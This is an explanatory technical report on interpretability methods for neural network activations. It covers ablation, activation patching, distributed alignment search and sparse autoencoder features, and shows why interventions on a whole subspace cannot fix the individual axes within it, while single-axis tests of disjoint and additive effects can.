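# Choosing axes for neural network activations by the separate downstream effects of changing one axis at a time

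## Activations, axes and interventions

A neural network is made of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The list at a given point is the network's *activation* there. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, with a separate activation for each token at every layer. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does by working out what information the activations contain and how later layers use it. This work nearly always starts by splitting the activation into parts, usually directions, which are fixed weightings of the numbers in the list. Infinitely many sets of directions can together hold the same information. One proposal for choosing among them is to change the activation along one direction at a time, keep the rest fixed, and see which of the network's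 behaviours change.

### Subspaces and their axes

An activation is a list of n numbers, so it is a vector that marks a point in n-dimensional space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map, and ordinary geometry applies to it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a deliberately small language model whose activation has 512 entries at the layer it examines. Activations in large models have thousands of entries.

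Only a small part of the activation space may matter for a given question. If none of k directions is a combination of the others, the points reached by adding up multiples of them form a k-dimensional *subspace*. The k directions are a *basis* for the subspace, each direction is an *axis*, and the multiples that lead to a point are its *coordinates*. If the axes are at right angles to each other and each has length one, the basis is *orthonormal*. An activation's coordinate along an axis is then the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the activation and the axis.

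Draw two perpendicular axes on a sheet of paper and mark the point 3 units along the first and 4 along the second. Now turn the pair of axes about the origin by an angle θ and leave the point where it is. Its new coordinates are

z₁′ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

z₂′ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

A turn of about 53 degrees gives the coordinates 5 and 0. The point has not moved and still lies 5 units from the origin. Any other angle would have done as well, so the plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases, and nothing in the plane itself marks one of them out. A change from one to another is a *rotation*. Specifying a rotation takes a single angle in a plane, three angles in ordinary space and k(k − 1)/2 in k dimensions, which comes to 120 for a subspace of sixteen. (Reversing an axis, or listing the axes in another order, also gives a new basis, but nobody minds which of those they get.)

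### Ablation, patching and readouts

One way to study activations is to collect many of them and look for a direction along which the coordinate rises whenever the text mentions, say, a landmark. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn that such searches often return directions that correlate with a concept but do not affect the network's output. To find out what the later layers use, one has to change the activation and observe the output.

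The crudest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component of the activation. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods destroy all the information the component carried. For example, when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the activations behind that answer carry the information that the text is in English, that it states a location, and that its subject is the Colosseum. Ablation can disturb any of these, and a wrong answer afterwards does not show which one was disturbed.

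*Patching* is more selective. It replaces a component's value with the value the same component takes on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model first runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with the chosen component overwritten by its saved value. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Taking the saved value from a different prompt changes what patching tests. For example, patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language of the text, and may leave its knowledge of landmarks unchanged.

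The component can be a whole layer, a subspace or one axis. The coordinate of the activation h along a unit-length axis u is u·h. A patch along u adds (u·h_source − u·h) u to the activation, which replaces this coordinate with the source's and leaves the activation unchanged in every perpendicular direction. Ablation instead replaces the coordinate with zero or its average. A *single-axis intervention* changes the coordinate along one axis of a subspace and keeps the others fixed, while a *collective intervention* replaces all k coordinates at once.

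A language model outputs a score, or logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, but an experiment needs one number, the *readout*, to represent the behaviour being studied. A common choice is the difference between two logits, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses such a difference to judge patches along single directions, in a task where the model must choose between two names, and notes that it equals the log-odds the model assigns to one name over the other. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probabilities because the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. However, the difference can change because one answer's score rose or because the other's fell, so a patch that merely damages the model may look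 like it has a specific effect, which is a reason to check the two scores separately.

### Neurons and learned directions

Researchers care about axes because they can label an axis (for example, "mentions of a landmark"), monitor the coordinate along it, and push activations along it to try to change the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues add that the volume of the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they see no way to understand or search such a space unless it breaks into components that one can understand separately. With a single label for a sixteen-dimensional subspace, researchers know roughly where to look. They would learn much more from a label for each of its sixteen axes, provided those are the right axes.

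The obvious candidates are the network's existing axes. Each entry of an activation list is a *neuron*, though in language models many researchers use the word only for the hidden units of one kind of block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an MLP neuron as adding its value times a fixed vector to the running total that the layers share. Finding neurons takes no extra training, and there are finitely many, so researchers can test them one by one. There are infinitely many directions in general, as Mueller and colleagues point out, so an exhaustive search over them is impossible.

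One argument against using neurons as axes is that many of them respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction spread over many neurons.

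Neurons can also be the wrong axes for a simpler reason. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network with two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first layer turns the pair of inputs by 20 degrees; the output adds the two neurons together, subtracts 1.8, and counts as "true" if the result is positive. The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose the first neuron carried the first input. Then patching it from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should give "true". The output is −0.26, which is "false". Turn the axes back by 20 degrees and the first coordinate is exactly the first input; the same patch along that axis gives 0.08, and the answer flips as it should. Each input has an axis of its own in this network, but neither axis is a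 neuron. (In a trained network nobody knows the angle beforehand, and Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, looks for it by gradient descent.)

Researchers are reconsidering the case against neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons were the legible units all along, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) report measurements that support this view. For most of the preceding three years, though, researchers had focused on directions learned from data.

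The standard tool for learning them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from the first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths a₁, a₂, … that are never negative. Its decoder tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a direction that training adjusts. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any one input. A direction together with its strength is called a *feature*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given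 token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text.

A feature that Bricken and colleagues found in their small model illustrates the naming, labelling and editing. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. When they subtracted the feature from the activation, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. When they held it at its highest observed strength while the model continued a count from 1 to 10, the continuation changed as expected from the feature's label, Arabic script.

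Training did not select for that agreement, because an SAE learns only from activations and its objective doesn't include what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use the downstream effects as an independent check. Other features do worse on this check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the output scores changed each time. They found that few features pushed the scores in one consistent direction, and they note that a feature with a clear description of when it is active may have a weak or unexpected effect. Such a description is therefore poor evidence of how the feature affects the output.

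SAE features are also not a basis in the strict sense. There are far more of them than dimensions, and their directions need not be perpendicular. But one can study the subspace spanned by the few features most active on a particular prompt. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) does this with sixteen features at a time.

### The downstream function

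All these experiments have a common form. Fix a prompt, and split the activation into its part inside the subspace and everything else:

h = r + z₁u₁ + … + zₖuₖ

The u's are the axes, the z's are the coordinates, and r is the remainder, which stays fixed. Ma and colleagues also keep in r the part that their SAE fails to reconstruct, so that omitting it isn't mistaken for an effect of the features. We choose values for the coordinates, run the rest of the network with its weights frozen, and record the readout. The readout depends only on the z's, so we write it as f(z₁, …, zₖ) and call f the *downstream function*. Ablating the second axis means evaluating f with z₂ set to zero or to its average, and patching it means evaluating f with z₂ taken from another run. A different prompt gives a different remainder and, in general, a different f.

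Two tables describe how f behaves near a point. Suppose the subspace has two axes and there are two readouts: f₁, the gap between "Rome" and "Paris", and f₂, the gap between an English continuation and an Italian one. With invented numbers, let

f₁ = 3z₁ + z₁z₂

f₂ = 2z₂

The *Jacobian* is the table of first derivatives, with a row for each readout and a column for each axis. Each entry is a slope, the rate at which that readout changes for a small move along that axis.

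| | along axis 1 | along axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3 + z₂ | z₁ |
| f₂ | 0 | 2 |

At the point (0, 0), the entries are 3 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 2 in the second, so a small step along either axis changes only one readout. At (1, 1), the first row becomes 4 and 1, so a small step along the second axis changes both readouts.

Each readout has a *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for each axis. The diagonal entries measure how the slope along each axis changes with position along that axis, and the off-diagonal entries measure how it changes with position along another axis. For f₂ every entry is zero. For f₁ the diagonal entries are zero and the two off-diagonal entries are 1, because of the product z₁z₂.

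With such a product, the effect of changing one axis depends on where the experiment starts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an AND gate, which needs both A and B. If both are missing, restoring only one does nothing, but if both are present, removing either one breaks the behaviour. The term z₁z₂ behaves the same way when one coordinate is switched between 0 and 1, starting from (0, 0) or (1, 1). This dependence is also a reason for care in applying the two tables to ablations and patches, because the tables describe small steps and these interventions can move the activation a long way.

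The tables also depend on the axes. If we rotate the axes in the example by 45 degrees, keeping the subspace, network and prompt the same, the slopes of f₁ at (0, 0) are about 2.1 and −2.1 along the new axes, and those of f₂ are both about 1.4. A step along either new axis therefore changes both readouts. We could label the original axes "landmark" and "language", at least near that point, but we could not label the new ones this way. The question is whether researchers can use such differences in how interventions affect a network's behaviour to choose axes.

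## Why acting on a whole subspace cannot choose its axes

Replacing everything an activation holds in a subspace cannot help researchers choose axes for that subspace. The later layers receive the same list of numbers whichever axes describe the subspace, so they produce the same output. This claim is limited, though. Some methods that patch whole subspaces do learn a rotation, and some operations on all the coordinates at once do depend on the axes.

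### The projector

Let b₁, …, bₖ be orthonormal axes of the subspace, and write them side by side as the columns of a matrix B. The coordinates of an activation h are the k numbers Bᵀh. Multiplying these by B gives a vector again, so BBᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace. The matrix P = BBᵀ is the *projector* onto the subspace. To patch the whole subspace from a source activation s, subtract h's part and add the source's:

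h′ = h − Ph + Ps = h + P(s − h)

Every other orthonormal basis of the subspace has the form BR, where R is a k × k rotation matrix (perhaps with an axis reversed). Such a matrix satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. The new axes therefore give the projector

(BR)(BR)ᵀ = BRRᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ = P

The rotation cancels, so h′ is the same vector as before. Every readout is therefore also the same, for every prompt and every source, and neither more data nor a more sensitive readout would distinguish the two sets of axes.

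Ablation is a patch from a particular source. Zero ablation sets s = 0, which gives h − Ph, and mean ablation sets s to the average activation m, which gives h + P(m − h). The axes enter both formulas only through P. This is also true of a partial edit, which moves the activation a fraction of the way to its patched value.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the patch in this form and point out that it covers every method ranked by CausalGym, a benchmark for locating concepts in activations. Those methods differ only in how they choose B. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, edited vision-language models that answered from an outdated remark in the prompt instead of from the current screenshot. They fitted sixteen directions at each of several late layers and subtracted a quarter of the change that the remark had caused within the span of those directions.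 This restored the right answer in 60 of 66 failures. Any rotation of the sixteen directions would have restored the same 60, so the result supports the subspace and says nothing for the individual directions. (Even the support for the subspace is loose, since a different subspace, fitted after shuffling the training pairs, restored 59.)

A single-axis patch uses only one piece of the projector:

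h′ = h + bᵢbᵢᵀ(s − h)

The k pieces b₁b₁ᵀ, …, bₖbₖᵀ add up to P, and rotating the axes within the subspace changes the pieces but not their sum. In the earlier example, f₁ = 3z₁ + z₁z₂ and f₂ = 2z₂. If we start at (0, 0) and patch from a source at (1, 1), turning the axes by 45 degrees puts the first axis on the line through both points.

| coordinates patched | change in f₁ | change in f₂ |
|---|---|---|
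| both, with either pair of axes | 4 | 2 |
| original axis 1 | 3 | 0 |
| original axis 2 | 0 | 2 |
| turned axis 1 | 4 | 2 |
| turned axis 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each original axis affects a different readout, while one turned axis affects both and the other affects neither. Patching both axes together gives the same result for either pair, so any test for disjoint or additive effects has to use the rows for single axes.

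The same algebra applies to reading information out of activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) considers a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions. Rotating the directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and a linear classifier that reads all the coordinates works equally well. But if one coordinate holds the whole signal, a 45-degree rotation spreads it over two, and a classifier limited to one coordinate can do worse. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that any single coordinate carries a particular signal.

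### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues use to look for the hidden angle in a network like their AND example, learns a rotation from interventions. This rotation determines blocks of axes, but not the individual axes within each block.

The method starts from a *causal model*, a small program that solves the same task as the network and whose variables have names. In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks the input is four objects w, x, y, z, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural program works out whether w = x, then whether y = z, and compares the results. DAS tests whether a trained network does the same, as follows:

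1. An n × n rotation matrix turns the n neurons of a layer into n new coordinates. The experimenter assigns one block of coordinates to the variable "w = x", another to "y = z", and leaves any others unassigned.
2. The program predicts the result of a swap. On the base input (A, A, B, C) the answer is "false". If "y = z" takes its value from the source input (D, D, E, E), the answer becomes "true".
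3. The network runs on the base input with the "y = z" block overwritten by its values from the source run. The inverse rotation turns the coordinates back into neurons, and the remaining layers run as usual.
4. A cross-entropy loss penalises the network's output for giving low probability to the program's answer. Gradient descent changes the rotation to reduce this loss, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

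The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. With a layer of 16 neurons and blocks of eight coordinates, the best rotation scored 100% on the training data. When Geiger and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons instead, none of the assignments they tried scored above 73%.

Let Bⱼ hold the axes of block j. Step 3 replaces the whole block, so the swap depends on Bⱼ only through the projector BⱼBⱼᵀ. Rotating the eight axes of a block among themselves, which can be done by 28 independent angles, leaves every swap and therefore the loss unchanged. The loss can favour one block over another, but gradient descent cannot use it to choose those 28 angles. The positions of the axes within a block therefore depend on the starting matrix and incidental details of training. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to BERT, a language model they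 had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a perfect match with two blocks of 256 coordinates, but each block has 32,640 undetermined angles, so a label on a single axis within it would describe nothing about BERT.

Later versions of the method keep this property. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning only the k vectors that span the block, but it still swaps the whole block. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter score, which checks that a subspace affects one attribute and leaves the others unchanged. For example, patching the "continent" feature from Tokyo into Paris should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia, but the answer to "People in Paris speak" should still be French. If the feature is a subspace of several dimensions, though, its score is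 the same whichever axes are chosen within it.

Whole-block swaps can also show how many dimensions an effect needs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) varied the size of the block and concluded that the effect of a language model's representation of correctness fits in at most five dimensions, which still leaves up to ten free angles. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a search for the carry digit in addition selected 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions in one model and 2,102 in another, leaving over two million free angles in each. Swapping these blocks produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that DAS tests a hypothesis under a specified family of interventions. If that family contains only whole-block swaps, DAS has not tested any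 claim about axes inside a block.

A one-dimensional block, unlike a larger one, cannot be rotated within itself. Only its sign can change, so swapping it is a single-axis intervention with the projector bbᵀ. In the AND network each input gets a one-dimensional block, so turning an axis changes the swaps and can change the loss. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching single neurons is often the special case in which the rotation matrix is the identity. But one-dimensional blocks require a causal model with a named variable for every axis, and the network may not fit such a model. In the 16-neuron layer, blocks of one coordinate reached 88%, while blocks of eight reached 100%. The axis found also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, for example, larger effects keep lowering it. A patch along a learned direction can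 also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Researchers can sometimes divide a block by running further interventions on its parts. Geiger and colleagues held the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside the block. In BERT, this split the block for the relation between two words (such as whether "dog" entails "mammal") into one part for each word, with 97 to 98% agreement. The method did not split the block for "w = x" into parts for the identities of the objects; agreement stayed near 50%, which is chance. The evidence for a division came from swapping only part of the block, and the division produced only smaller blocks.

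### Renaming the axes and turning the activation

"Rotation" has two meanings in this literature, with opposite consequences. So far it has meant a change of description, in which the axes change from B to BR and the coordinates from z to Rᵀz, but the activation stays the same.

An experimenter can also keep the axes and turn the activation. If Q is a k × k rotation matrix, this intervention replaces the coordinates z = Bᵀh by Qz:

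h′ = h − Ph + BQBᵀh

The part of the activation inside the subspace keeps its length but changes direction. The later layers therefore receive different numbers, and the model's behaviour can change.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, rotated activations within whole subspaces of ten language models while they continued short story openings. Guda excluded the direction of the token the model was about to predict, then took the twelve remaining directions along which activations varied most between prompts. Applying a fixed random rotation within this subspace at every generated token changed the first token in 64% of cases. In 42% of cases, the model produced a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story. Rotating within the next sixteen directions changed the first token in 28% of cases and the kind of response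 in 9%. Rotating within a random twelve-dimensional subspace changed the kind of response in 1.5% of cases.

So behaviour depends on where an activation points within these subspaces, but this does not show that the subspaces have preferred axes. Guda drew the rotation uniformly at random, and the uniform distribution over rotations is the same in every orthonormal basis. The experiment's expected results would therefore have been identical if it had started from another orthonormal basis of the same twelve-dimensional subspace.

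### Operations that treat each coordinate separately

The proof covers interventions computed from h, s and P alone. An operation that changes all k coordinates at once can still fall outside the proof if it handles each coordinate separately.

Clipping each coordinate at 1 can give different results in different axes. An activation at (1, 1) is within the limit and does not change. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same activation has coordinates of about 1.41 and 0. Clipping the first to 1 moves the activation to about (0.71, 0.71) in the original coordinates. Capping the length of the whole component, by contrast, gives the same result in all orthonormal axes.

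Resampling depends on the axes when each coordinate gets its value from a different, randomly chosen text. If half of all texts put the activation at (1, 1) and the other half at (−1, −1), resampling the two coordinates independently also produces (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which no text produces. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees so that the first runs through both original points, the second coordinate is always 0, and independent resampling produces only those two points. Taking both coordinates from the same text is an ordinary collective patch, and its result doesn't depend on the axes. The choice of axes also makes no difference if the activations are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, because the coordinates are then independent in every orthonormal basis.

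Some published methods contain operations whose results depend on the choice of axes. Guda also shuffled the coordinates of a much larger subspace and flipped their signs at random, and the same shuffle in other axes would have produced different activations. *Boundless DAS*, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of a block by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and swapping it in that proportion. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix M, the swap is h + BMBᵀ(s − h), and a rotation no longer cancels unless the weights are equal. The loss therefore depends on the individual axes early in training. As training proceeds, the method pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and the axes inside the final block become arbitrary again.

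### Axes that are not perpendicular

Directions learned from data are seldom at right angles. Let v₁, …, vₖ be independent directions, the columns of a matrix V, and write the part of h in the subspace as z₁v₁ + … + zₖvₖ. The coordinate zᵢ is no longer the product of h with vᵢ, because the other directions contribute to that product too. It is uᵢᵀh, where uᵢ is a second vector whose product with vᵢ is 1 and whose product with every other v is 0. (These u's measure coordinates; they are not the axes.) Inside the subspace, the matrix U of these vectors is the inverse transpose of V. Ablating one coordinate gives

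h′ = h − vᵢuᵢᵀh

The result of ablating one axis depends on all the others, because uᵢ must be perpendicular to them. Take the point (3, 4) again, with v₁ horizontal. If v₂ is vertical, the first coordinate is 3, and ablating it moves the point to (0, 4). If v₂ is at 45 degrees instead, u₁ becomes (1, −1), the first coordinate becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and ablating it moves the point to (4, 4). The point moves in opposite directions even though v₁ is the same. An ablation result for one non-perpendicular axis therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the other axes. A step of fixed size along v₁ avoids this problem because it depends only on v₁.

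Projecting out v₁ as if it were the only axis avoids the u's and always gives (0, 4). But it also removes some of what lies along a slanted v₂, so projecting out each axis in turn doesn't remove the whole plane. Projecting out the 45-degree axis next leaves the point at (−2, 2), when removing the plane should leave (0, 0). The pieces vᵢuᵢᵀ, however, sum to V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is the projector P. *A Unified Approach for Coupled Beam Optics in Accelerators* (2026) proves, for planes that describe the motion of particle beams, that this expression stays the same under every invertible change of basis, and the algebra holds in any number of dimensions. Collective interventions therefore have the same effect however the axes are rotated, stretched or slanted within the subspace.

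Ma and colleagues face this problem with sparse autoencoder features. They avoid solving for coordinates by taking each feature's strength from the autoencoder's encoder, and they remove the feature's contribution, which is its strength times its direction. They build a comparison set by mixing the sixteen contributions with a rotation that keeps their sum fixed. Keeping all sixteen therefore gives the original activation with either set, and removing all sixteen leaves the same remainder. The two sets can give different results only in experiments that keep some contributions and remove others.

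## Two tests for single axes: disjoint effects and additive effects

Researchers who change one axis at a time might want the effects to be disjoint, meaning that each behaviour responds to only one axis, so that they can label the axes separately. They might also want the effects to be additive, meaning that the effects of single axes add up to the joint effect, so that they can predict the outcome of all 2ᵏ combinations of changed and unchanged axes from k experiments.

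### The table of effects

Choose some readouts and a set of k axes. Run the network once unchanged, and then once more for each axis, with that axis's coordinate ablated or patched. The effect of axis j on readout i is the difference this makes:

Eᵢⱼ = fᵢ(axis j changed) − fᵢ(nothing changed)

These numbers form a table with a row for each readout and a column for each axis. The effects are *disjoint* if every row has at most one nonzero entry, meaning no readout responds to more than one axis. A column can have several nonzero entries because one axis can affect several readouts. For very small steps, each column is the step size times the matching column of the Jacobian.

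Measured effects are rarely exactly zero, so researchers use scores such as Targeted Probe Perturbation, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) propose in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They take texts that each belong to one of several related classes and train a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise each class from the activations. For each class, they find the SAE features that contribute most to its probe, ablate up to 50 of them, and measure the accuracy of every probe. The results form a square table in which only the diagonal should change. In the version that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes, the score compares the accuracy lost by the targeted probe with the average accuracy lost by three others. Each column of the table represents a set of features, so it cannot support a label for any single feature. The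 probes also read the SAE's output directly, so a good score means that the features separate the classes within the activation, but does not show what later layers do with them.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, let the later layers run. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and found the SAE feature that correlated best with each value, such as "past tense" or "science". They then set that feature to five times its highest observed strength and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. The features usually had the intended effect, but they had many others too. With a standard SAE on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the effect on the intended value averaged about 0.3 times the summed effects on the values of unrelated concepts. The best type of SAE reached 0.84 on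 the same model. (There are seven to nine unrelated values in each sum, so a feature that affected everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14.)

A poor score may be due to the network rather than the choice of axes. Huang and colleagues, whose RAVEL benchmark scores subspaces in a similar way, point out that a model may not represent two attributes separately. In that case, no choice of axes would give a perfect score.

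### Interactions

Two axes give four states of the network: neither axis changed, only the first, only the second, or both. The *interaction* of the two axes on a readout f is the second finite difference

I₁₂ = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

The interaction between two axes is the joint effect of changing both minus the two single effects. It also equals the effect of changing the second axis after the first has changed, minus the effect of changing the second axis before the first has changed. It is therefore zero exactly when the effect of each axis does not depend on the state of the other. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, picture the four states as the corners of a rectangle and plot the value of f as a height above each corner. The interaction is zero when a single plane passes through all four plotted points.

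For larger sets, let δ(A) be the joint effect of changing every axis in the set A. The three-way interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

I₁₂₃ = δ(123) − δ(12) − δ(13) − δ(23) + δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3)

The general rule is inclusion and exclusion, also known as the Möbius formula. For a set T of |T| axes,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) δ(A), summed over all subsets A of T

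Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply this formula to ablations of a language model's components. For a single axis, I is just the single effect. For any larger set, the joint effect is the sum of I over all the nonempty subsets. Effects are *additive* if I(T) is zero for every set of two or more axes, because only the single effects then remain in that sum. (Game theorists call I(T) the Harsanyi dividend, and *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) lists this decomposition among its axioms.)

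Let f = z₁z₂z₃. At (1, 1, 1), setting any one or more coordinates to zero changes f from 1 to 0, so every δ is −1. Each pair then has an interaction of −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and the three-way interaction is −1 + 3 − 3 = −1. The single effects sum to −3, the pairs add 3 and the triple adds −1, which gives the joint effect of −1. If we instead start at (0, 0, 0) and patch towards (1, 1, 1), the single effects and pairwise interactions are all zero, and the three-way interaction is 1. An experimenter who tested only pairs, with the third axis held at 0, would wrongly conclude that the effects were additive.

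Checking pairs of axes is enough if the check is repeated for every combination of changes to the other axes. This is because a three-way interaction is the difference between a pair's interaction with the third axis changed and with it unchanged, and larger interactions are defined the same way. But sixteen axes have 120 pairs and 65,536 combinations of changed and unchanged axes. Tsang and colleagues need fewer runs because they test each pair against only two backgrounds, one with all other coordinates at their original values and one with all of them at the baseline. The number of runs then grows with the square of the number of axes, but they have to assume that backgrounds mixing original and baseline values produce no further interactions.

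### A worked example

Let the readouts be y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂). Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The activation is (3, 1), so the readouts are 3 and 1. Ablating a coordinate sets it to zero.

On the original axes, ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 1), and ablating the second leaves (3, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees splits the activation into (2, 2) along the first turned axis and (1, −1) along the second. Ablating the first turned axis leaves (1, −1), with readouts 1 and 0. Ablating the second leaves (2, 2), with readouts 2 and 2. Ablating both axes of either pair leaves (0, 0).

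| | original axis 1 | original axis 2 | turned axis 1 | turned axis 2 | both, with either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| change in y₁ | −3 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| change in y₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The original axes pass both tests because each changes only one readout, and their single effects, (−3, 0) and (0, −1), add up to the joint effect (−3, −1). The turned axes fail both tests because each changes both readouts, and their single effects add up to (−3, 0), which leaves an interaction of −1 on y₂.

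The missing unit arises because y₂ cannot fall below zero. Ablating the first turned axis lowers x₂ by 2, from 1 to −1, but lowers y₂ by only 1, from 1 to 0. If y₂ were equal to x₂, the two effects on it would be −2 and +1, and they would add up correctly, but the turned axes would still fail the test for disjoint effects.

### How the tests relate

If a readout depends on the same single axis at every state, its effects are additive. They are also additive under a weaker condition, that at most one axis can change the readout at each state, even if that axis differs between states. Take any two axes and their four states. If changing axis 2 changes the readout at one state, changing axis 1 does nothing there. Changing axis 1 also does nothing at the state reached by changing axis 2, because changing axis 2 back would change the readout there too. The four values therefore form two pairs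 of equal values, which cancel in the interaction. The same argument works with the axes exchanged, and if neither axis changes the readout, all four values are equal. This holds for every pair of axes at every setting of the other axes, so all larger interactions are zero too.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan et al., 2023) proves a version for slopes. If each output has a nonzero slope along at most one axis at every point, and the function has continuous second derivatives, then the function is additive. The smoothness condition is necessary. For example, max(z₁, z₂) has a nonzero slope along only one axis everywhere except on the line z₁ = z₂, but its interaction between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. So in a ReLU network, slopes can be disjoint almost everywhere even though ablations interact.

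Additive effects need not be disjoint. For example, the readout z₁ + z₂ is additive but responds to both axes. When Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered two features at once in language models, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. They call this property "disjointness", but this report calls it additivity. These were largely the same features whose effects had spread over many unrelated concepts. Being able to predict combined effects is therefore no evidence that each feature controls only one thing.

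Effects that are disjoint at one state may not be additive, and they may not be disjoint at another state. In the earlier example with f₁ = 3z₁ + z₁z₂ and f₂ = 2z₂, the effects of patching each axis from (0, 0) towards (1, 1) are disjoint, but f₁ has an interaction of 1. If we start at (1, 1) instead, ablating the first axis to zero changes f₁ by −4 and ablating the second changes it by −1, so the effects are not disjoint there.

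Backup mechanisms are a harder case. Suppose the readout is max(z₁, z₂) and the activation is (1, 1). Ablating either axis alone has no effect, because the other supplies the same value. The row contains only zeros and so passes the test, although ablating both axes changes the readout by −1. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so one has to ablate something else first to tell them apart.

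### Additivity and the Hessian

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) uses derivatives to define levels of increasingly complex interaction between the inputs of a smooth function. At the lowest level, two inputs never affect the same output at the same point. This corresponds to disjoint effects at every point. At the next level, two inputs may affect the same output, but their mixed second derivative is zero, so changing one does not change the output's slope along the other. This corresponds to additive effects. Higher levels allow nonzero mixed derivatives up to some order.

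To see why additivity is a condition on second derivatives, take a rectangle with one corner at (a₁, a₂) and the opposite corner at (b₁, b₂). If f has continuous second derivatives, its interaction over the rectangle is an integral:

f(b₁, b₂) − f(a₁, b₂) − f(b₁, a₂) + f(a₁, a₂) = ∫∫ ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ dz₁ dz₂

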